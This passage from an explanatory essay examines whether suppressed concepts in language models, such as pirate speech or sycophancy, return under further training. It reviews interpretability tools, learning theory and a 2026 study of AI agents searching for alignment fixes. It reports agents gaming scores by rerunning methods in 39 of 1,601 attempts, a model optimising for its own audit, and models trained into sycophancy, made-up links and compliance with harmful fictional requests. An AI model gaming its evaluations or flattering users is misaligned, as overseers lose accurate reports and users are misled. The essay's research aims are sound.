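Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the model used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. In one attention layer, one piece responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to words such as "there" and "it", which often come before those forms. The pieces they examined in that layer had weights in several attention heads, which might explain why studying one head at a time so often gives an incomplete picture. As a demonstration, they edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

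### How much the tools leave unexplained

As of June 2025, Goodfire had tested the previous version of this method only on toy models. One of these had five features, and when the method was given 20 pieces, it correctly used five and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The 2026 results for a real language model are less clear-cut.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when the pieces replace its weight matrices and Δ is left out. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would have produced an equally good model.

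| Strength of the pieces | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Full if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Full if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82 per cent figure means that all the pieces together nearly reproduce the model, but a list of all of them doesn't explain much. The lower rows test whether the few pieces that supposedly matter are enough. At a loss of 2.94, the model gives the correct token about 20 per cent less probability on average than the original. That sounds much better than recovering 12 per cent of the compute, though both describe the same result, because the end of a training run uses a lot of compute to lower the loss very little.

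Longer attacks do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives a divergence of 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every possible attack, but they accept that theirs isn't robust to 160 steps.

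Sparse autoencoders also fail to capture everything in a network's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues cite figures showing that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in one layer's activations, so even these could miss up to 15 per cent of it. The model they studied differs too much from GPT-4 for a close comparison.

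Forecasting relearning is even harder, because a part of the network that has no effect on the output now may affect relearning later. In the networks of Saxe and colleagues, for example, an intact layer next to a layer at zero sped up relearning. Deleting the intact layer would not change the output, so a perfect decomposition would give it an importance of zero.

Another measure from Bushnaq and colleagues records how strongly the current activations drive a piece, whether or not that piece affects the output. This could reveal an intact early layer that still detects the pirate concept, but it would miss an intact later layer that no longer receives any signal. A forecaster would have to test what each unused piece could do if training reconnected it, which is a different task from explaining what the model does now.

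### When a new encoding is the same concept

A geometric criterion counts two encodings as the same concept if they point the same way or have the same shape. Suppose the pirate concept comes back along a direction at right angles to the old one. By that criterion, this is a new concept and the suppression has held, even though the model outputs "matey" again. Conversely, the old direction might carry the vocabulary of naval history after retraining, and a developer who monitored only that direction would wrongly conclude that the pirate concept had returned.

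Comparing whole shapes works better for the days of the week, because one could recognise a circle of seven states in calendar order even if training had moved or rotated it. But pirate speech, treated as simply present or absent, has no such arrangement to compare. Shape also can't distinguish between concepts that share it, such as the months of the year and the hours on a clock face, which are both cycles of twelve.

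A functional criterion asks what the encoding does. The new encoding counts as the same concept if it passes two tests:

- **Reading:** it is active on the same kinds of input as the old one.
- **Writing:** strengthening it makes the model talk more like a pirate, and deleting it makes the model do so less.

Both tests are necessary. The time of day passes a reading test on the weekday ring, since later hours shift the activations slightly towards the next day. It fails the writing test, because moving along the ring doesn't change the hour the model predicts. Bhalla and colleagues reach a similar view about groups of features, which they say belong together because of when they are active rather than their directions.

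The functional criterion correctly identifies a pirate representation at right angles to the suppressed one, but the result depends on which inputs and effects the researcher chooses. A retrained model might write "be" for "are" and never say "matey", or talk like a pirate only when a question mentions ships. The researcher therefore has to choose the test questions, the effects to measure and a threshold before training resumes, because otherwise almost any result could count as a successful forecast.

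Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, is a harder case. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution suggested detecting when a model uses it and training the model not to, to stop sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. McGrath replied that a model without theory of mind would be really bad, because it couldn't infer what users want. He thinks sycophancy almost certainly requires theory of mind too, so the intervention has to target the right part of the circuit.

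For example, a user writes that 7 + 5 = 13. A helpful model has to represent the user's belief in order to explain the mistake, and a flattering model needs the same belief in order to agree with it. The two uses may share a representation, in which case the geometric criterion can't separate them. A reading test can't separate them either. The difference is in the effect on the answer, which one could measure as

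flattery = log *p*(model endorses 13, if the user believes 13) − log *p*(model endorses 13, if the user believes 12)

This difference is zero for a model that understands the user's belief but doesn't let it affect the verdict. It has to be measured in endorsements rather than mentions, because a good correction would also mention 13. If the difference grows when training resumes, flattery has returned, regardless of which direction encodes it. Suppression therefore has to target the connection between the user's belief and the verdict, and a forecast has to specify which connection will form.

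### Following a concept through training

A label that was right before training may be wrong afterwards. McGrath said in the interview that interpretability researchers don't yet have a good account of how representations evolve in pretraining, which is one reason Goodfire started with later stages of training. His colleague Dan Balsam suspects that some representations form in sudden steps once earlier ones are in place. If so, a forecaster couldn't predict them just by extending a slow trend.

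The results on later training are mixed. Prasad and colleagues' probes still worked after reinforcement learning, but the concept in Lo and colleagues' pruned model moved.

Engels and colleagues found that a probe can work well at one layer of a network and fail at a nearby one. They fitted a probe for the weekday circle at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and used it to change the model's answers. On their scale, where a more negative number means a stronger effect, it scored −2.58 at layer 8 but 0.03 at layer 6. A probe restricted to the plane that a sparse autoencoder had found had a weaker effect at layer 8 (−2.01) but a much stronger one at layer 6 (−2.32). The experiment compares layers of one fixed network, not stages of training, but it suggests that the probe with the strongest effect now won't always be the one that keeps working as training continues.

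Researchers could measure drift by fitting a new probe to the same labelled examples at intervals. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the representation has moved. If both fail, the concept may have gone, or it may have taken a form that this kind of probe can't read. Editing the representation the new probe found would then show whether it still affects behaviour.

Small changes in a concept's direction can add up even if each check shows almost no change. Suppose the direction turns by 5 degrees between checks, each time in a random new direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between one check and the next is always 0.996, but the cosine with the original direction falls to about 0.68 after 100 checks and about 0.15 after 500. Another weakness of the geometric criterion, then, is that it would count every encoding as the same concept as the one before it,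 but not the last as the same concept as the first. Researchers can use geometry to follow a concept from one check to the next, but they have to use its function to decide whether it is still the same concept.

Refitting a sparse autoencoder at each check can also cause false alarms. Bhalla and colleagues point out that separate training runs can divide the same curve in different, equally valid ways. A Monday feature might therefore disappear between two checks because the new autoencoder divides the week differently, even if the network hasn't changed. Matching groups of features instead of single ones should reduce these false alarms.

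### Whether a compact description exists

All of this assumes that a network has parts that researchers can list and follow. A sceptic could say that a large network has no compact description. Every concept might depend slightly on thousands of weights, so any short description would omit small contributions that further training can strengthen.

Several results fit this view. Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding more features, and the pieces that parameter decomposition rates as important recover only about a tenth of the training compute on their own. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features for irreducible shapes. Days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but the researchers found few other shapes they could interpret and don't know why. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that calling their pieces a network's true mechanisms requires accepting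 that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

The best evidence against the sceptic is that the decomposition uses about the same number of pieces however many are available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which approximate a layer's calculations with sparse features, used nearly every feature they had. If the model had no natural parts, we would expect the decomposition to use the extra pieces too. But this result comes from one small model, and the same decomposition breaks under a long attack, so its pieces aren't a complete account of the model.

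Some apparent complexity may also come from studying one example at a time. McGrath notes that researchers explain how a model adds 17 and 54, then separately explain how it adds another pair of numbers, and hope the explanations fit together. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Explaining that module would replace many of the separate explanations. If one can find the parts of a network that could restore the pirate concept, a forecast about the concept doesn't require a compact description of the whole network.

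A developer might also train a network so that a simple description of it becomes more accurate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, show that erasing a harmful concept without damaging useful abilities is possible in the linear setting but infeasible in the general nonlinear case. They therefore rewrite the training data so that the model first reasons about whether a request involves something unsafe and then decides how to respond. This simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless representations, which makes linear erasure more effective.

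In experiments, this greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), including unfamiliar kinds, while the models stayed good at maths and coding. But further training, unlike a jailbreak, changes the weights. If later data reward answers without the reasoning step, gradient descent could spread the concept out again.

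## What a science of learning would have to supply

A science of learning would have to let developers predict from the data, the network and the optimiser what the network will learn, in what order, and how fast. They would also need to be able to predict the effect of changing any of the three, such as halving the share of pirate text or doubling the size of the network. Without such predictions, a developer who knows how a network represents pirate speech today still can't tell whether next month's training will bring it back.

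Developers of large models mostly can't predict the results of training. McGrath's essay for Goodfire describes the usual process as guess-and-check, in which developers train the model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and train again. He allows one exception, the scaling laws that predict a model's average loss from its size and the amount of data. But average loss doesn't show which concepts the model has learned, so scaling laws can't be used to predict when a suppressed concept will return.

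### What one gradient shows

McGrath's feature scores for the pirate text, which average activation times inner product with the gradient over all tokens, are a direct attempt to find out what a text will teach. To see what a score measures, suppose we multiply the feature's contribution to the activations by 1 + *s*, where *s* is small. If the feature has activation *a* and direction *d*, and the gradient at that token is *g*, the loss changes by about

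*s* × *a*(*d* · *g*)

The score is the rate at which the loss changes as we turn the feature up everywhere in the text. A negative score means that more of the feature would lower the loss, so training pushes towards the feature.

Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Activation of the pirate feature | Inner product with the gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "be" | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
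| "matey" | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| "twelve" | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The score is the average of the last column, about −0.43. The gradient lies most strongly along the pirate direction at "twelve", but that token adds nothing because the feature is inactive there. This is a serious problem for forecasting relearning, because if a developer has suppressed the pirate feature until its activation is zero at every token, its score will also be zero, however strongly training on the text would push the model towards it. Leaving out the activation would avoid this, but it would also give scores to thousands of features unrelated to the text.

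Even a perfect score would describe only the next small training step. In the two-route model with a slow second route, the gradient at the start shows nearly all the movement in the fast route, but if the developer blocks that route, the model eventually learns the whole concept through the slow one. Forecasting a whole run would require knowing how the gradient changes as the weights change, and McGrath considers the drift in what a model's components mean perhaps the hardest problem for his programme. A reading taken before training can be misleading. Training on flattering data made Qwen sycophantic even though the data pushed slightly against its sycophancy direction.

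### Which concepts come first

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for a property of the data that determines the order of learning. They wrote a program *G* that draws shapes from a list of concept values *z*, such as colour and size. They defined the concept signal as

σᵢ = |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*z*ᵢ|

which is how much the picture changes when one concept changes. Switching from bright red to bright blue changes the pixels more than switching between two shades of purple, so colour has a stronger signal in the first case.

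Researchers trained an image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. They then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. The stronger they made a concept's signal, the fewer training steps the model took to reach 80 per cent accuracy on that concept. Early in training, the model instead drew something close to one of the familiar kinds of circle, and the relative strength of the colour and size signals determined which.

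The model could also draw small blue circles before ordinary requests produced them. In some of the five runs, ordinary requests worked after about 8,000 steps, while in others they never worked reliably. But from about 6,000 steps, Park and colleagues could get the right picture in every run, either by adding a "blue" component to the model's internal representation of the request or by asking for an exaggerated blue. The gap was larger with photographs of celebrities. After 2 million steps, a model still didn't produce women in hats when asked, but it did when they intervened on its internal representation.

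The same thing could happen with relearning. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts might not notice that pirate speech has returned until thousands of training steps after steering the activations could have brought it out. This is an extrapolation, because Park and colleagues studied concepts that a model was learning for the first time. Their measure is also hard to apply to language, because it requires the program that generated the data, and nobody has such a program for pirate speech.

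### Frequency, strength and the size of the network

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a study from Goodfire and several universities, asked which parts of a dataset only a large network will learn. They started with a simple linear network that has room for *N* features and learns several tasks at once. They define

utility of a feature = frequency of its task × strength of the feature within the task

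and prove that the best such network keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. A rare task therefore has to compete for space with the minor features of common ones.

Their equation for how this network changes during training also yields a forecast for relearning. Suppose that a network with room for five features trains on a mixture of ordinary and pirate text. The ordinary text has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, and the pirate text has one feature with strength 1. A developer has suppressed the pirate feature until the network captures only 0.01 per cent of its signal, and the fifth ordinary feature has taken its place. The pirate returns only if its utility is higher than that of the feature that replaced it. The time it takes to get back to half its full signal is

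*t* = ln(100) / (2 × difference in utility)

| Share of pirate text | Utility of the pirate feature | Utility of the fifth ordinary feature | Time to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.036 | 36 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.038 | 192 |
| 3% | 0.030 | 0.039 | never |

Cutting the share of pirate text from 10 to 5 per cent makes relearning take more than five times as long, and at 3 per cent the network doesn't relearn the pirate concept at all. So gradient descent may not restore a useful concept if other features make better use of the network's limited space. But a network with room for six features would relearn the pirate concept even at 3 per cent, after about 750 units of time, because the sixth ordinary feature is less useful, with a utility of only 0.027.

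A science of learning should supply forecasts like this one, which gives the outcome and its timing from the data, the size of the network and the training rule. But this forecast applies only to a linear network in which pirate speech shares nothing with ordinary speech. Nobody knows how many features a language model has room for or the utility of each one.

Huang and colleagues tested their ranking on networks of different widths that learned 32 tasks, and the losses matched the predictions. They then withheld a rare task for many steps at a time and supplied all the missed examples in a single batch. Small networks briefly encoded the task after each batch, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger networks kept some of what they had learned and built on it the next time. The proposed explanation is that a large network can learn the common tasks so well that their gradients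 become too weak to overwrite the rare task.

They also pretrained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, one of which was to compare two tokens by a hidden ordering. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions. The models learned the comparison task less well when the examples came in widely spaced bursts than when the same number of examples came at a steady rate.

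To measure interference, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would improve performance on the comparison task. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, in a model with 20 million parameters, and almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02, in a model with 1 billion. Training on ordinary text therefore disturbed the task much less in the larger model.

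Among studies of the order of learning, the burst experiments come closest to testing relearning, because a network partly forgets a task and then sees it again in training. But ordinary training weakened the task, not a developer's attempt to suppress it. If the result carries over to suppressed concepts, tests on small models will lead developers to overestimate how well suppression lasts in large ones. A few pirate passages scattered through a large corpus might have no lasting effect on a small model, while their effects accumulate in a large one. Huang and colleagues caution that they didn't test still larger models, or models trained for much longer than usual.

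### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer who can predict which behaviours a dataset will strengthen may not need to know the order or speed of learning. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to make this prediction for preference data, where each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

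Their more accurate method works as follows:

1. **Group the features.** Run a sparse autoencoder on the responses and put features that tend to be active together into the same group.
2. **Group the examples.** Put together examples whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response is the preferred one.
3. **Compare.** In each group of examples, calculate how much more often the features are active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Then subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

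Suppose that a feature for web links is active in 60 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones when the question is on a sensitive subject, and in 30 and 25 per cent on other subjects. The gap is 40 percentage points on sensitive subjects and 5 on others, so the score is 35, and we would expect training to add links to answers on sensitive subjects in particular. We subtract the second gap because preferred responses may simply be longer, which would make many features more common in them on any subject.

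Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, then trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on it with DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (*R*² = 0.9). A second method, which predicts how the response to a particular kind of prompt will change, reached an *R*² of only 0.58, partly because many of its groups of prompts make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

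Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the study, describes some behaviours the methods found. The model learned from the data to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction and to add links, almost always made up, to answers on sensitive subjects. Sycophancy hardly changed overall, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. A developer running an ordinary test for sycophancy would probably have missed this.

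The study measured both the predicted and the observed changes with sparse-autoencoder features, so anything the model learned that no feature captures wouldn't lower the high *R*² of 0.9. The safety result is less open to this objection because a separate test of whether the model refuses unsafe requests confirmed it. The *R*² also doesn't show how much the model's activations add to simple word counts, since counting links in the responses might also predict an increase in links. Goodfire sells a product based on the method, so replication by others would be useful.

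Predicting a behaviour wasn't always enough to prevent it. Goodfire reports that its interventions only partly reduced the invented links and couldn't fully remove the sycophancy about physics.

The theory behind the study describes where preference training should end up, but not how long it takes. Such training maximises a reward while penalising departures from the original model. Its ideal result is

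final probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. We can use this to work out what should happen to a suppressed concept. Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of pirate talk by e⁵, or about 148. If suppression has left the model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking like a pirate, training raises it to about 13 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, it rises only to about 0.015 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so this limit doesn't apply there.

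Bhalla and colleagues say in a footnote that if a behaviour is too improbable before preference training, the training almost certainly can't teach it without damaging other abilities. This suggests an experiment in which researchers suppress a concept to different degrees and predict how far DPO will restore it. The *R*² of 0.9 doesn't show whether such predictions would be accurate, because nobody had suppressed a concept in the model beforehand.

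Other work also tries to connect a behaviour to the data that cause it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal representations of a dataset and add the result to the model's activations before fine-tuning. If this makes the model show a bias, they predict that fine-tuning on the data will do so too. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts instead with a model that has already learned to comply with harmful requests during DPO. It used probes to identify the examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. The method therefore correctly predicted the effect of changing the data, but it required a full training run first. Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, points out that such experiments are much easier when researchers have access to the whole training process.

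### How more data can change the preferred solution

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks which of several solutions the data favour. It doesn't follow a single network through training. Instead, it considers every possible setting of the weights and gives each one a probability according to how well it predicts the data. A solution is a region of similar settings that work well, and its free energy *F* is minus the logarithm of the region's total probability, apart from a constant. The solution with the lowest free energy is therefore the most probable. For large datasets,

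*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss at the best point in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient.

λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Suppose we accept any weights whose loss is within some tolerance of the best. If we halve the tolerance, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of 2^λ. For one weight *w* with loss *w*², the acceptable range shrinks by √2, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is much flatter near zero, the range shrinks by only 2^¼, so λ is ¼. Solutions with many interchangeable settings of the weights have a low λ, and the theory treats them as simpler.

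In a hypothetical example, a network trained on a mixture of ordinary and pirate text could learn either of two solutions. One models only ordinary English. The other also models pirate speech, so it predicts the text better but requires more precise weights.

| | Ordinary English only | With pirate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, *L* | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Learning coefficient, λ | 10 | 50 |
| *F* with 1,000 examples | 569 | 795 |
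| *F* with 10,000 examples | 5,092 | 4,961 |

The simpler solution has the lower free energy with 1,000 examples, but the pirate solution has the lower free energy with 10,000. The switch happens at about 7,100 examples, because the pirate solution's advantage in loss grows in proportion to *n*, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only with ln *n*. If the developer dilutes the pirate text so that the difference in loss falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the switch happens at about 15,400 examples.

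This is a Bayesian version of McGrath's claim that blocking a rewarded lesson "will eventually fail". If the pirate solution has a lower loss, enough data will favour it, however complex it is. Complexity decides the outcome in the long run only if both solutions predict the data equally well.

But *n* counts training examples, not training steps, and the formula doesn't include the weights from which training starts. The free energies are therefore the same for a network with a suppressed pirate concept and one that never had it, so the formula can't be used to predict how much faster the suppressed network will relearn it. It is also uncertain whether gradient descent reaches the solutions the theory predicts. Wang and Murfet (2026) assume in *Patterning* that it does, and describe this as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

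### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet, of the research organisation Timaeus, use the theory to choose training data. They start by measuring susceptibilities, which describe how a structure inside the network responds to a small change in the data:

change in structure = χ × change in data

If one extra unit of repeated phrases strengthens a circuit by 0.2, a developer who wants to strengthen it by 0.1 would add half a unit. With many structures and many kinds of text, χ is a matrix, and a generalised inverse of it gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. This procedure is a form of reshaping that Wang and Murfet call patterning.

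Wang and Murfet's first experiment used a language model with two layers and 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" when "the" appears again. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then multiplied those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models from scratch at each setting.

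The circuit almost never formed with a multiplier of 0, and it formed sooner than usual with a multiplier of 2 or 4. At 4, the models often had three attention heads performing the circuit's function instead of one or two. Removing the reward for a circuit should prevent it from forming, so the result at 0 is mainly a check that the susceptibilities had identified the right tokens.

The second experiment is more informative because the task had two solutions that gave the same answer on every training example. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. A network could check the nesting, or it could just check that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. To find out which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are incorrectly nested.

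Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 30 trained models and designed two new datasets. They trained 100 new models on each, and another 100 on the original data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | Make nesting more complex, so that models count | 0.004 |
| Extra strings with almost equal counts | Make counting more complex, so that models check nesting | 0.497 |

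Both datasets shifted the models in the predicted direction, and with the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. The strings with almost equal counts were meant to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes. A forecast can therefore predict the right outcome from the wrong mechanism, which makes it risky to apply the same reasoning to another case.

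The bracket experiment resembles a developer's problem when a model can fit the data equally well with or without the unwanted concept. Emergent misalignment may be such a case, if a narrow habit of writing insecure code fits the data as well as a generally bad character does. The pirate text is different because a model of ordinary English predicts it less well than a model of pirate speech does. Adding plain sums that only dilute the pirate text wouldn't remove that difference in loss.

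Every model in these experiments learned its structure from scratch. Wang and Murfet could forecast which structure would form, but a test of relearning would begin with a network that had been trained and then edited. One could run this test on the bracket task by training a network to check nesting, suppressing that ability, and using the susceptibilities to predict which further training strings would restore it.

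### Whether a general theory is within reach

Each of these programmes covers a small part of what a developer would need. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that the parts will eventually combine into a theory they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, which often describes averages over many particles without following each one. They want quantitative predictions that anyone can check by experiment, and an account of where the theory stops working.

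Their evidence includes several results that already predict something about training. In deep linear networks, such as those studied by Saxe and colleagues, gradient descent learns the strongest relations in the data first, and the equations predict when it learns each one. In many networks, the steepest curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. Another theory gives a rule for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that a good setting found on a small model can be reused on a large one. They also point out that different networks often develop similar representations, which would be surprising if no general laws were at work.

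One of the solvable cases they discuss might be useful for relearning. If training changes the weights only slightly, the network's output is approximately a linear function of those changes. A training step on example *x*′ then changes the output on another example *x* by about

learning rate × *K*(*x*, *x*′) × error on *x*′

where *K*, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two examples, and the error is the target minus the output. Suppose *x* is a prompt that used to produce pirate speech and *x*′ is a recipe from a cookery book. If *K* is close to zero for every recipe, training on the book shouldn't bring the pirate back. If it is large for many of them, the pirate might return without any pirate text. Hinton and Plaut's calculation for unpractised pairings was an early example of this kind of reasoning.

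Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to this linear case. If so, a developer could estimate the effect of later training before running it. But the approximation assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed, which Simon and colleagues consider one of its main weaknesses. The approximation would be least reliable when relearning builds a new representation, as it did in the model that Lo and colleagues pruned.

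They also answer several objections from people who doubt that a theory is possible or worthwhile, including that capable researchers have been looking for one for decades without success. They reply that today's large networks provide many new regularities to explain, that more people from other sciences now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. This is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that the search will succeed.

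Another objection is that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to such models will take a long time, but argue that theories of individual parts can be useful before then. For example, the rule for adjusting learning rates helps developers train a network efficiently. Much work remains, however, because the rule does not predict what the network will learn.

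The most serious objection to using learning mechanics to study concept suppression is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain behaviour that people care about. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They say learning mechanics can't answer questions about meaning by itself, and they expect interpretability to connect it to behaviour, much as biology lies between physics and psychology. They also note growing calls to put interpretability on firmer foundations, including one by Sharkey and colleagues in 2025. A forecast about pirate speech would therefore need interpretability to identify the concept and learning mechanics to predict its growth, but neither field can yet do this reliably in a large model.

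Some critics say we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think we need both, and the work on individual concepts supports them. Park and colleagues could calculate a concept's signal because they had written the program that drew the pictures, and Huang and colleagues could calculate utilities because they had chosen the tasks and their frequencies. A developer working with ordinary text would first have to measure how much knowing about pirates helps to predict that text.

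A final objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people to work on the theory with AI for some time, and argue that a theory people can understand would help them oversee AI systems. They expect the open problems they list to be solvable within the next decade. The achievements they describe mostly concern networks learning for the first time rather than relearning. Saxe and colleagues' equations do yield a formula for relearning time, but to apply it to a suppressed concept in a language model, researchers would need to know the strength of every route by which the concept could return.

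## Why current practice is called piecemeal engineering, and whether the charge is fair

McGrath's complaint about guess-and-check is part of a broader charge that developers build AI systems by piecemeal engineering. According to this charge, developers find fixes by trial and error, aim each fix at a single failure, and can't say beforehand where it will stop working. All three criticisms could be made of a developer who tries five ways of suppressing pirate speech and keeps the one with the best test score. The developer may not know why that method scored best, how it affects the model's honesty, or how much further training it will survive.

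One part of the charge can be true without the others. A builder who has loaded a hundred beams until they broke may have no theory of why beams break, but still knows roughly how much the next one will carry. For suppression, the unknown limits matter most, because durability is a limit on how much retraining a network can undergo before it relearns the concept.

### Who makes the charge

In 2017, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting a conference award for work with Benjamin Recht, because its techniques often worked but the people using them often couldn't explain why. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, publicly disagreed, arguing that engineers have often built useful things, such as the steam engine, before anyone had a theory of them.

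More recent versions of the charge are about controlling what a model learns. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho writes that developers train models on curated data while "crossing our fingers", and retrain them on different data when something goes wrong. His example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it extremely sycophantic. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", and Ho thinks better tools might have helped the company find the cause.

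McGrath's essay for Goodfire compares training to a very expensive lottery ticket. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of a model that uses too many emojis. The developers change the data, train again, and hope the model uses fewer emojis but still some. He also said in the interview that inoculation prompting looks at first like "a little bit of a bodge", but he praised the principle behind it. So McGrath doesn't object to simple fixes, as long as someone understands why they work.

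Goodfire sells the remedy it recommends. Dan Balsam said in the interview that the company's deals start in the seven-figure range, and it had just raised $150 million. The remedy also involves a lot of trial and error. McGrath expects to need "extensive empirical iteration", and he describes finding a good measure and optimising for it as the basic driver of success in machine learning. He wants developers to be able to see more while they do this.

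### An experiment with 1,601 attempted fixes

The best test of how far trial and error can go comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which reports work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

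Five agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. The score for each safety test was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that closes half of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only some of them.

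For each failure, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models nearly always behaved better when another AI system questioned them over several turns. This is good evidence that fixes found by trial can transfer. But when the agents worked on only one test instead of a varied set, the results didn't generalise.

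For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers 20 per cent. But the 28 researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted, whereas the agents' figure for each kind of failure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison mainly shows how much it helps to try again. Picking the best of many attempts also favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score.

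The agents needed little new insight. Almost all (98 per cent) of their sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023. Giving the agents a human researcher's starting idea made no clear difference. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduces safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias, with little human help.

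### Whether the fixes combine and last

A fix for one failure can damage something else. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced performance on tests of general knowledge, maths or instruction following. Even so, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, so they say it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

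They also warn that reducing one alignment failure can make another worse. For example, consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can strengthen bad tendencies the model already has.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran further searches for methods that reduce all ten failures together. Twelve agents worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model, and both searches succeeded. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been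 optimising for that audit, so the result is weaker evidence than a result on a hidden test would be.

These joint searches answer much of the complaint that developers fix one failure at a time. They don't show that fixes found separately will work together, because the agents looked for a new solution that suited all ten.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model that has stopped flattering users might start again after a month of training on programming problems, and a developer couldn't predict from the study whether it would.

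### Failures that no test covered

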